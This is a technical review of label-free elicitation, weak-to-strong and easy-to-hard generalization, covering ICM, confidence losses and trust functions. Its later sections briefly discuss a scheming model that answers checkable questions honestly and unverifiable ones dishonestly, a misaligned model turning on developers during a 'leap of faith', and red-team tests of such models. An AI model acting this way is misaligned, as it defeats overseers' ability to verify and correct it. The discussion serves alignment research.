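*D* is the set of labelled statements, and *θ* is the base model. For each statement *x*ᵢ, ICM puts all the other statements and their labels into the prompt and takes the probability the model assigns to the label *y*ᵢ. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Four labels that the model predicts with probability 0.9 score 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42, compared with about −2.77 if it predicts each with probability 0.5.

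A set in which every label is True is also very easy to predict. To exclude it, ICM counts the contradictions, *I*(*D*), using rules such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The overall score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - I(D)$$

Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and lower it to 30 or 20 if the search rejects too many labels. At 50 the penalty for contradiction is tiny. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 9 points, while a contradictory pair costs 2, because the formula counts each pair in both orders. They did find that maximizing the score left many contradictions in place, so the search repairs these directly. It runs as follows:

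1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight. With none, the model has too little context to grasp the task. With random labels on everything, the search tends to get stuck.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
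4. Accept the change if *U* has risen. If it has fallen, accept the change anyway with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

The search can escape a bad start because it occasionally accepts a worse score. With the published settings, it accepts a 5-point drop about 61% of the time at the beginning and about 2% of the time after a thousand steps. Labelling took between two and four steps per example. Once all the examples are labelled, the researchers either put the labels in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

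*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of where the supervision comes from. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as their joint probability under the pretrained model: the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. ICM optimizes a related score, based on the probability of each answer given all the others. The two can differ a good deal, because ICM can give a high score to unlikely answers that support each other. Suppose a model gives probability 0.89 to two claims both being false, 0.09 to both being true, and 0.01 to each mixed case. "Both false" is then about ten times as probable as "both true". But if one claim is true, the other is true with probability 0.9, so ICM scores "both true" only slightly below "both false".

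On this theory, the supervision is already in the pretrained model, and a search for coherent answers works when the model's prior approximates the truth well. Qiu and colleagues prove a supporting result for a setting with some correct labels, where coherence acts as a regularizer. They show that, among regularizers of this type, the prior that best approximates the truth, in practice a pretrained model, gives the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy. The fully label-free case rests on a conjecture.

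### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models to test ICM on judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K-verification), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). They also tested it on telling which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task on which human annotators scored only 60%. The table gives test accuracy. The figures for ICM and the reference labels come from fine-tuned models, and the untrained figures are rounded.

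| Task | Untrained model | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (ground truth) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (ground truth) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdsourced) |
| Author gender | 65% | not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% (ground truth) |

The Alpaca result needs careful interpretation because each crowdsourced training label came from one annotator, while each test answer is the majority view of four. A model that outperforms the crowdsourced labels on Alpaca agrees with the majority more often than a single annotator does.

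The researchers at first thought these figures were too good to be true. They re-ran the experiment on files with the labels removed, and one of them replicated it on the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code. They also tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked as well. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched ICM's, but training on these gave clearly worse results. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's mistakes follow the model's own understanding of the task, which makes them less confusing to learn from.

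For a more practical test, the researchers trained a chat assistant. A version of ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses using only the description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Thousands of long responses do not fit into one prompt, so this version splits the data into parts, trains on most of them and relabels the rest. The researchers trained a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model on these labels and another reward model on the same number of production-grade human labels, then trained one assistant against each. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the unsupervised one was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

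That comparison somewhat favors ICM. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, and it was probably trained on human ratings, so the test measures agreement with Anthropic's existing preferences. When Wen and colleagues compared the two reward models directly on a standard benchmark, the one that used 5,000 human labels was better on average. On two difficult parts of the benchmark it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the other reward models were close to guessing. ICM beat human supervision that used only 512 labels, by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The claims have also become more modest. The June 2025 announcement reported that a Claude 3.5 Haiku reward model and assistant both outperformed their human-supervised counterparts. In the January 2026 revision, which used a stronger model, the assistant only matches its counterpart and the reward model does worse.

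The researchers designed one task to be impossible. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. ICM was instructed only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance because a model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with mentioning the sun.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. Their team included Fabien Roger, a co-author of the ICM paper. They built substitutes that take less compute from three ingredients, leaving out the direct optimization of mutual predictability.

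The crudest method places a few examples with random labels in the prompt, half True and half False. Bootstrapping uses the model's untrained guesses as examples in the next prompt, then repeats this with the new guesses. When candidate answers contradict one another, enforcing consistency means labeling the one the model is most confident in as true and the rest as false.

Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered between the untrained model and one given ground-truth labels. This resembles PGR, except that the untrained model replaces the weak supervisor as the baseline.

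| Method | Share of gap recovered by prompting | Share recovered by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Random labels can help because examples show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take. On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought the model within a percentage point of prompts with correct labels. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones, and bootstrapping closed most of the difference. So a good part of what looked like elicited knowledge came from the base model learning that it should answer True or False. Much of the rest came from feeding the model's answers back to it and removing contradictions. Bootstrapping may still raise mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on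 earlier ones, but the study shows that a compute-heavy search for mutually predictable labels is unnecessary on these datasets.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a label leak in TruthfulQA. The dataset pairs each question with several answers, and the consistency rule required two answers to share a label exactly when their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the dataset offers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all wrong. Under the rule, they must be all true or all false, so a model that recognizes one obvious error can label the other three correctly. Because the rule came from the answer key, the 90.9% on TruthfulQA is not a fully label-free result.

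ICM was difficult to replicate. With the official code and settings that the original team confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked near 65% and drifted down to 60%. Finding the best point to stop the search requires labels. Other researchers reportedly had similar trouble. ICM is also slow because every step re-reads the whole set of labelled examples. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. In the comments under the 2025 announcement, a reader who had been replicating the method agreed that consistency was a much larger factor than the paper suggested, and also pointed to the guiding words in the prompts, such as "truthfulness".

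A group independent of the original team got better results. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei ran ICM on moral judgements with four open models. On about 2,000 everyday cases, ICM's labels matched those of human annotators at least 81% of the time for every model, more often than the chat versions of the same models did. Results varied by type of judgement. The accuracy of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 67% to 96% on common-sense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on which of two experiences is more pleasant.

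They also asked whether people of various groups have, or should have, various human rights. Base models erred in about 12% of cases, chat models in about 10% and ICM in 4%. This benchmark suits ICM because the desired answer is always to affirm the right, and identical labels are the easiest to predict from one another. Alizadeh and colleagues did not try bootstrapping or random labels, so their study confirms that ICM can work for other researchers but does not show that it was needed to elicit these judgements.

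### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Eliciting a skill means getting a model to use an ability it acquired in pretraining, while teaching a skill means adding an ability the model lacked. Fine-tuning on correct labels can do both, and the two effects cannot be separated in the comparisons above because Wen and colleagues used only about 2,000 training examples per task.

Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K and Alpaca, where many more labelled examples were available, using about 30,000 of them. Fine-tuning on ground truth improved by roughly 10 percentage points. The label-free methods improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed could prevent the collapse, but larger datasets still brought little or no gain. The team did not run ICM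 at this scale, but they think it might fall behind in the same way.

They explain the difference by saying that large fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new. Correct labels can contain facts that the model has no way to work out and so could not include in labels it writes itself. Part of the gain on Alpaca might come from learning what the annotators tend to like. The reward model trained on 5,000 human labels also suggests that human labels can teach something new, since its advantage was in mathematics and difficult chat, where the other reward models did poorly.

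Whether a label-free method "matches ground truth" depends on how many correct labels the comparison model was trained on. In an invented example, a pretrained model scores 50% before fine-tuning, 69% with a label-free method, and 70% after training on 2,000 correct labels. The label-free method has recovered 95% of the gap. If training on 30,000 correct labels raises the score to 80%, the same method has recovered only 63%. Developers who can get tens of thousands of reliable labels should use them. On a task that nobody can grade, no such labels exist and the label-free result may be the best available, but it will be limited to what the model learned in pretraining.

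### Which results go beyond what people know

Most of these experiments withhold answers that people already had. The table shows where each test got its correct answers.

| Test | Source of the correct answers | Could people supply them unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| The ten CCS datasets | Existing benchmark labels | Yes |
| GSM8K-verification | Known solutions, with a check of the steps by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes |
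| TruthfulQA | Reference answers | Yes, with some research |
| Alpaca and the moral judgements | What people said | Yes, by definition |
| Claude assistant | Scores from another reward model | No independent answer exists |
| Author gender | What the bloggers reported about themselves | No, annotators were near 60% |

Tests that withhold the answers are weaker evidence about superhuman tasks, since pretraining leakage may inflate the scores. Canavan and colleagues argue that datasets with this leakage make the methods look better than they are. Their stress tests belong with the work on easy-to-hard generalization.

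The Claude assistant is the most realistic product in the table, but the experiment can't detect when an answer is better than the scoring model can recognize. If the unsupervised assistant had been right where the scoring model was wrong, it would have lost points.

On the remaining task, predicting an author's gender, the model outdid the people who tried, and the correct answers came from neither of them. The task requires only a narrow skill, picking up statistical regularities of style, and a system that has read billions of pages has an obvious advantage at it. Judging a research plan or a million lines of code is very different. The task also lacks the danger that ARC described, in which a model reports what people would believe. That danger arises only when people share a wrong opinion that the model can reproduce. On the 48 pairs that the annotators labelled for training prompts,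 they were right 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance, so there was little shared opinion to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues give this danger as a reason not to expect their own simple methods to work on very powerful models, where the methods could elicit a consistent and salient human mistake instead of the truth.

They also re-ran the gender task, and the base model reached about 75% with no examples or training, instead of 65%. The prompt format may explain the difference, because the original prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models tend to continue with numbers. Prompting the model with many correct labels raised accuracy to about 78%. In this version the model was already 15 points more accurate than the annotators without any elicitation algorithm, which left only about 3 points for ICM or bootstrapping to recover.

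## What does it add to weak-to-strong generalization?

The methods above start with no labels. On many hard tasks, people can supply some labels, though many may be wrong, and weak-to-strong generalization starts from those. A label-free loss term then only has to correct the labels. The best evidence that this can work comes from the weak-to-strong paper of December 2023, and later studies have narrowed the conditions under which it does.

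### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family that span seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The supervisor learned from the correct answers to half of a dataset and labelled the other half for the student.

They did this for three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets, converted to yes-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects. The second was chess puzzles, where the model must give the best next move. The third was ChatGPT's reward modelling data, where the model predicts which of two replies a person preferred. The student nearly always outperformed its supervisor, but the share of the gap it recovered (PGR) varied a lot by task.

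| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | Most helpful addition | Effect of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss | Median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing labels up a chain of models of increasing size | Higher PGR, especially for large students |
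| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Fine-tuning the student on the text of the conversations first | PGR rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

The additions for language and reward modelling use no labels. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred. The idea was to make the difference between good and bad replies more salient. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so this step may have leaked some information about quality.

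The researchers tested a true consistency term by having the student reword each question and penalizing it for answering the two versions differently. This did not improve results on the language datasets they tried, although they had not tuned it carefully. They still list consistency among the properties a good method should aim for, along with the ability to disagree with wrong labels.

One experiment addresses the worry about pretraining leakage. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, label photographs for a newer vision model that had never seen a classification label. The student reached 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so the PGR was about 0.4. Weak-to-strong gains are therefore possible without human answers in pretraining, at least for recognizing objects.

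### How the confidence loss works

A student trained on weak labels can do well in training by learning the task or by learning to predict its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this imitation. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once. Stopping training when accuracy peaks helps, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

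The confidence loss counters imitation by mixing the student's own answers into its training labels. For a yes-no question, let *f* be the probability the student gives to "true" and *f*ᵥᵥ the probability the weak supervisor gives. The loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f,\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w + \alpha\, \hat f\,\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when *f* equals the target, which is written second. The hardened answer *f̂* is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0, without using any label. The weight *α* sets how much *f̂* counts.

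Suppose the weak label is 0 and the student gives the claim a probability of 0.9. Without the extra term, the target is 0 and training pushes the student towards calling the claim false. With *α* = 0.75, the student's 0.9 rounds to 1 and the target becomes 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The pressure on the student's raw score is the difference between its probability and the target, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.15. The student's probability falls towards 0.75, so it still calls the claim true.

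The effect depends heavily on the weight *α*. When the weak label is 0 and the student's answer rounds to 1, the target equals *α*, so the student can overrule a fully confident supervisor only if *α* is above 0.5. Burns and colleagues raised *α* to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) used 0.2 because its small training batches made the term unstable. At that weight, the student's "true" prevails only if the supervisor gave the claim a probability above 0.375, meaning the supervisor was already unsure. The paper reports that the term slightly improved students from the GPT-2 series, which is about what one would expect from such a low weight.

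The rounding also relies on the data being balanced. Burns and colleagues had made their datasets half true and half false, so they chose the cut-off that rounded exactly half of each batch to 1, rather than using 0.5. Suppose a batch contains four claims to which the student gives 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.30. The claim at 0.90 rounds to 0, which is reasonable if half the claims are false but not if three are true. In most cases the adjustment made little difference. For unbalanced data, they say the cut-off should be based on the supervisor's predictions.

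The same arithmetic protects the student's errors. In the table, *α* is 0.75 and the student always disagrees with its supervisor.

| Correct answer | Weak label | Student's probability | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0.9 | 0.75 | Keeps a correct answer |
| False | 0 | 0.9 | 0.75 | Keeps an error that the weak label would have fixed |
| False | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Keeps a correct answer |
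| True | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Keeps an error that the weak label would have fixed |

The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the target is the same whichever answer is correct. Whether the term helps depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees with the supervisor. Suppose they disagree on 100 yes-no questions. If the student is right on 70, following it instead of the supervisor cuts the errors from 70 to 30. If the student is right on only 40, following it raises the errors from 40 to 60. Nobody can tell these cases apart without some correct answers.

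### What the weak labels and the confidence term each contribute

The weak labels indicate which concept people want. Contrast-Consistent Search often failed to find that concept, since a probe could sort film reviews by whether the prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed". Weak labels make this failure much less likely. If they are 70% accurate on a balanced yes-no task, they match the truth 70% of the time but match the random word only half the time, so training towards them favours truth.

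However, the supervisor's rule, whatever it is, always agrees with the labels, so with enough data the student does best by copying it. The confidence term discourages this copying. EleutherAI, a research group that tested the method on open models, describes this in Bayesian terms. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, but the pretrained student may start with a higher prior on the truth. A label-free term relies on that prior.

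Burns and colleagues' schedule fits this division of labour. They started *α* at 0 and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, so the student learned from the weak labels first and its own answers counted only later. Students trained with the term repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few of the most successful cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with their training labels. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, stopping training at the ideal moment raised PGR by about 0.15 without the term but only by about 0.05 with it.

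The confidence term helped mainly when the student was much larger than the supervisor, and it was slightly worse than plain training for small students. EleutherAI also found little clear benefit with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. Its standard runs, which included the confidence term, gave a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The term did better than plain training on 16 of them, but the average gain was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.135). Training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers, then repeating the process, brought no consistent gain. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already have drawn out nearly everything the model knew about these tasks. It also warns that the result may not carry over to larger models, where Burns and colleagues saw the large benefit.

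### When weak errors are easy to copy

The confidence loss assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are harder for the student to learn than the task itself. Burns and colleagues tested a case where the mistakes were easy to learn. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The second result varied a lot between tasks, and the loss still helped on several.

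They also compared sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. In a simplified experiment, they generated errors by flipping labels at random. The student could not predict these errors and became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors and barely improved on it. PGR therefore depends on the pattern of the mistakes as well as their number.

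Human mistakes are likely to be closer to the second kind, since a future model will probably be able to predict them. In the 2023 experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. That is encouraging, but it may have happened because small models make mistakes that are hard for large ones to predict. We can't assume that human mistakes will be as hard for a superhuman model to predict.

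Several theoretical papers also identify this problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that in regression with biased weak labels, neither training briefly on the labels nor cleaning them up first is guaranteed to recover the true function. More data does not help, because the bias does not average out. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the student's error in classification and traces the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time, and training must not run too long.

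Theory also gives cases where the gains are large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that in a simple class of two-layer networks, the student's error can scale as the square of the supervisor's. With that scaling, cutting the supervisor's error by a factor of 10 cuts the student's by a factor of 100. If training stops at a different time or the target is more complicated, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

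The choice of examples can also introduce mistakes. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied image datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer. A classifier might learn to tell cows from camels by looking for grass or sand, and then fail on a cow in a desert. The researchers varied the share of such unusual examples in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labelled for the student.

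In their theory, the student always gained when the two shares were equal and it had enough data. When the shares differed, the gain shrank and could vanish even with unlimited data. Experiments on four image datasets showed a similar pattern. If the supervisor had learned from skewed data, the student gained less when its own data was more balanced. A team that has a biased supervisor label a balanced set of questions may therefore see a smaller gain.

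### Choosing which weak labels to trust

Since 2025, several studies have used confidence or agreement to select labels instead of adding a term to the loss. Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident. They still use the supervisor's labels, but with a loss that penalizes disagreement with a wrong label less severely. When the student gives the supervisor's label a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6 under ordinary cross-entropy and 0.99 under the mildest setting of the new loss, so a few wrong labels have less influence.

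The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with average relative gains of 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets. It did worse in the other three, all of which had supervisors trained on skewed data and students that learned from balanced data. In that setting, selecting examples added 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while the gentler loss function added about 1 point or less. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss function on language tasks without selecting examples and found no improvement. The students in the newer study were vision models whose internal features stayed fixed, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuned language models.

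*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) divides the questions differently, using a classifier trained to predict whether the strong model knows the answer. For questions the classifier predicts the model knows, the method uses the model's own labels. For the rest, it uses the weak labels after smoothing them over a graph that links the examples. With Qwen models of 1.8 and 14 billion parameters, the supervisors scored between 79% and 84% and the ceilings were between 90% and 93%, leaving about ten points to recover. The paper reports that selection improved generalization. Like the confidence loss, though, the method depends on the model being right when it seems to know the answer.

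In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) make the most useful comparison for judging label-free selection. They trained students on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, using labels from the smallest model in each family, and tried different rules for choosing which labels to keep. Two of the rules need no correct answers. One keeps the labels in which the supervisor is most confident, and the other keeps those on which two separate supervisors agree. The third uses a "trust function", a small network that predicts from the supervisor's hidden state whether the supervisor's answer is right. Training this network requires correct answers, but to a different set of questions.

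| Training labels | Accuracy, OLMo2 13B (supervisor: 1B) | Accuracy, Qwen3 14B (supervisor: 0.6B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Weak labels, chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels, supervisor most confident | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Weak labels, two supervisors agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels, chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

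For OLMo2, agreement between supervisors recovered about 3 of the 7.4 points available, and confidence recovered little more than 1. For Qwen3, both label-free rules did worse than choosing labels at random. The trust function did nearly as well as correct labels for both models. Across eight pairs of models, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found no significant difference between the trust function and correct labels in five, and a significant advantage for the trust function in one.

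Burns and colleagues had earlier found that keeping only the labels the weak supervisor was most confident in helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70–80%. Supervisors are often confident about easy questions that the student would have got right anyway, and two similar supervisors may agree on the same mistake. The trust function can learn to recognize the supervisor's errors because it is trained on examples of them marked wrong.

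The trust function needs some reliable labels on related questions. It works on new datasets with the same format but gets worse when the format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It has not been tested on superhuman work, since every score depends on known answers. Still, using a modest number of correct labels from a related task worked better here than both label-free rules. Researchers can now run many such comparisons cheaply, and Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision as the test problem for AI agents that do alignment research.

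### Combining weak labels with better oversight

Developers can also use scalable oversight to improve the weak labels themselves. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about the 2023 paper, Jan Leike describes ways to use the two approaches together. He considers them complementary and thinks either could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly, but he expects developers to mix them in practice.

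| Combination | How it works |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted ratings, then weak-to-strong training | People compare answers with help from an AI. The strongest model learns a reward model from their ratings. |
| Debate, then weak-to-strong training | People judge some debates between AI systems. A strong model learns to judge new ones. |
| Splitting tasks, then weak-to-strong training | An AI splits a task until no further split is possible. A reward model trained on weak human labels supervises the smallest parts. |
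| Weak-to-strong training of the assistant, then oversight | Developers train an assistant on human examples or ratings and then use it inside a scheme such as debate. |
| Oversight, then weak-to-strong training | The same two steps in the opposite order. |
| One method for each kind of task | Oversight covers tasks that people can check with help. Generalization covers the rest, such as tasks where checking is as hard as doing the work. |
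| Weak-to-strong model as an examiner | Developers train the main model with oversight, then score it with a reward model trained on human labels. |
| Assisted people as examiners | Developers train the main model on a weak-to-strong reward model. People with an AI assistant then look for faults in its behaviour. |

Developers could add a confidence term to any of these where a strong model learns from human labels. Ansh proposes a version that explicitly includes one. Raters ask a model to criticize both of its answers, then choose the better one and record how sure they are. Developers then train a reward model either on only the confident choices or on all of them with an added loss that favors confident predictions. The AI criticism improves the labels, and the added loss is meant to limit the damage from the remaining mistakes.

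Many of Leike's combinations end in a reward model, and he says his team had not yet studied whether such a reward model holds up when another model trains against it. A reward model can score well on a fixed test and still fail under long training, because the other model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates. If a confidence term has kept an error in the reward model from being corrected, that is the kind of weakness such training would find. PGR does not measure this, since it scores the student only on a fixed set of questions.

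Leike also roughly estimates how much each part needs to contribute. He aims to align models with up to 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective pretraining compute as a human-level model. He guesses that plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of these orders, and that people can judge work one or two orders beyond what they can produce. Oversight or other methods would then have to cover the remaining one or two. He calls the figure an educated guess with large error bars. By this estimate, even a label-free term that doubled the reach of weak labels would leave much of the gap to other methods.

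### The leap of faith

Leike's main reservation concerns tasks that nobody can evaluate. Developers can test weak-to-strong training where they have answers, and perhaps pay for a very expensive check now and then. On other tasks they take a "leap of faith on generalization", which he says he is not a fan of. A superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were taking that leap, which would make it a natural moment for a misaligned model to turn on them. He would rather use weak-to-strong training to check other methods, or to reduce the number of human judgements that oversight requires.

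Li and Cai (2026) make part of this worry precise in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They ask whether unlimited unlabelled data can reveal if a student will improve on its supervisor, and they construct two situations that look identical without correct answers. Every input contains three coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. The true answer is ½*u* + *v* in the first situation and −½*u* − *v* in the second.

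| | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Truth is −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student drops *v*, which was the part of the label that was right in the first situation and the part that was most wrong relative to its size in the second. Training on weak labels therefore hurts in the first situation and helps in the second. The inputs, the labels and the student's answers are the same in both, so no consistency check on those answers could distinguish them.

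Li and Cai also show that a few correct labels can be enough to settle whether training helped, and that the number needed to choose among several supervisors depends on how the supervisors differ, not on the size of the student's representation. Their proofs cover only students that learn linearly, such as a simple classifier on fixed features. EleutherAI similarly concluded from its uneven results that even when a model generalizes as hoped, someone needs a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm it.

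Those few correct labels must come from questions that people can check. A scheming model, which deliberately works against its developers while appearing to cooperate, could answer those questions honestly and the others dishonestly. Ansh suggests testing for this by having one team train models to undermine a method while another tries to make it work anyway. He thinks this test is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong techniques, but he also does not see how to become confident that they would work on a scheming model. A confidence term would not help with such a model, because the term reinforces whatever answers the model already gives.

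## What does it add to easy-to-hard generalization, and where do both fail?

Weak labels concern the hard task itself but contain mistakes. Easy-to-hard generalization uses labels with few mistakes, but they belong to easier questions.

### Early results on easy training data

In 2024 Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), measured how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. They took four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college physics, and split each into easy and hard by measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They then gave a language model up to ten easy examples in its prompt, or trained it lightly on 160 of them, and tested it on the hard questions. Their score compares this with training on hard questions:

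$$\text{Supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

This is the same kind of score as PGR, and all three terms are accuracies on hard questions. The score was between 70% and 100% in most of the experiments.

Easy labels could even be a better choice than hard ones. When hard labels cost twice as much to collect, training on easy ones gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also did better on college science when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Such error rates are plausible, since experts correctly answer about 90% of one standard set of exam questions and at most 72% of a set of graduate-level science questions.

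Hase and colleagues explain their result much as Wen and colleagues explain theirs. They think the model already has the skill, and a few examples of any difficulty bring it out. They argue that the examples do more than show the model the answer format, because accuracy changed with the difficulty of the examples even when the format stayed the same. But Shrivastava and colleagues later succeeded with random labels, which suggests that showing the format still accounts for part of the benefit.

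Transfer weakened as the training examples got easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Hase and colleagues could only test questions with known answers, and they say the results may not extend to unsolved scientific problems. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining.

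Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, also used unlabelled hard questions. Judging a solution is often easier than producing one, so they expected a model that judges solutions to generalize to hard problems better than a model that writes them. They trained judging models on competition mathematics problems of levels 1 to 3, for which they had solutions, and used them to score attempts at problems of levels 4 and 5, for which they kept only the questions. In one experiment, a model with 34 billion parameters wrote 1,024 attempts at each problem, and a vote weighted by the judge's scores picked the answer. This method solved 52.5% of the 500 test problems.

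Sun and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and DPO, using the judge's scores as rewards. It reached 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels, but its results by level are less impressive.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to problems of all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |
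| Solutions to easy problems only | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Easy solutions, then PPO on easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Easy solutions, then PPO on easy and unlabelled hard problems | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Easy solutions, then DPO on easy problems | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Easy solutions, then DPO on easy and unlabelled hard problems | 49.6% | 10.7% |

Leaving out the hard solutions did not hurt performance on hard problems, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. But nearly all of the later improvement came on easy problems, where labels existed. The reported averages imply that about 260 of the test problems were hard, so adding unlabelled hard problems to PPO training led to about two more of them being solved, and adding them to DPO training led to about fourteen fewer. Sun and colleagues also decided when to stop each run by checking its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. That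 check requires answers to hard problems, which developers would not have for a task that nobody can grade.

### Easy for whom?

Later tests have been less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how language models do on a question, not by what people think of it. They collected the answers of thousands of models from a public leaderboard and fitted a formula from educational testing:

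$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *β* is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of being right when its ability equals the difficulty, and an 88% chance when its ability is two units higher.

One study sorted each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven instruction-following models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at some gaps the models did worse than without fine-tuning. Training on easy groups or hard groups didn't give consistent gains over the whole range of difficulty.

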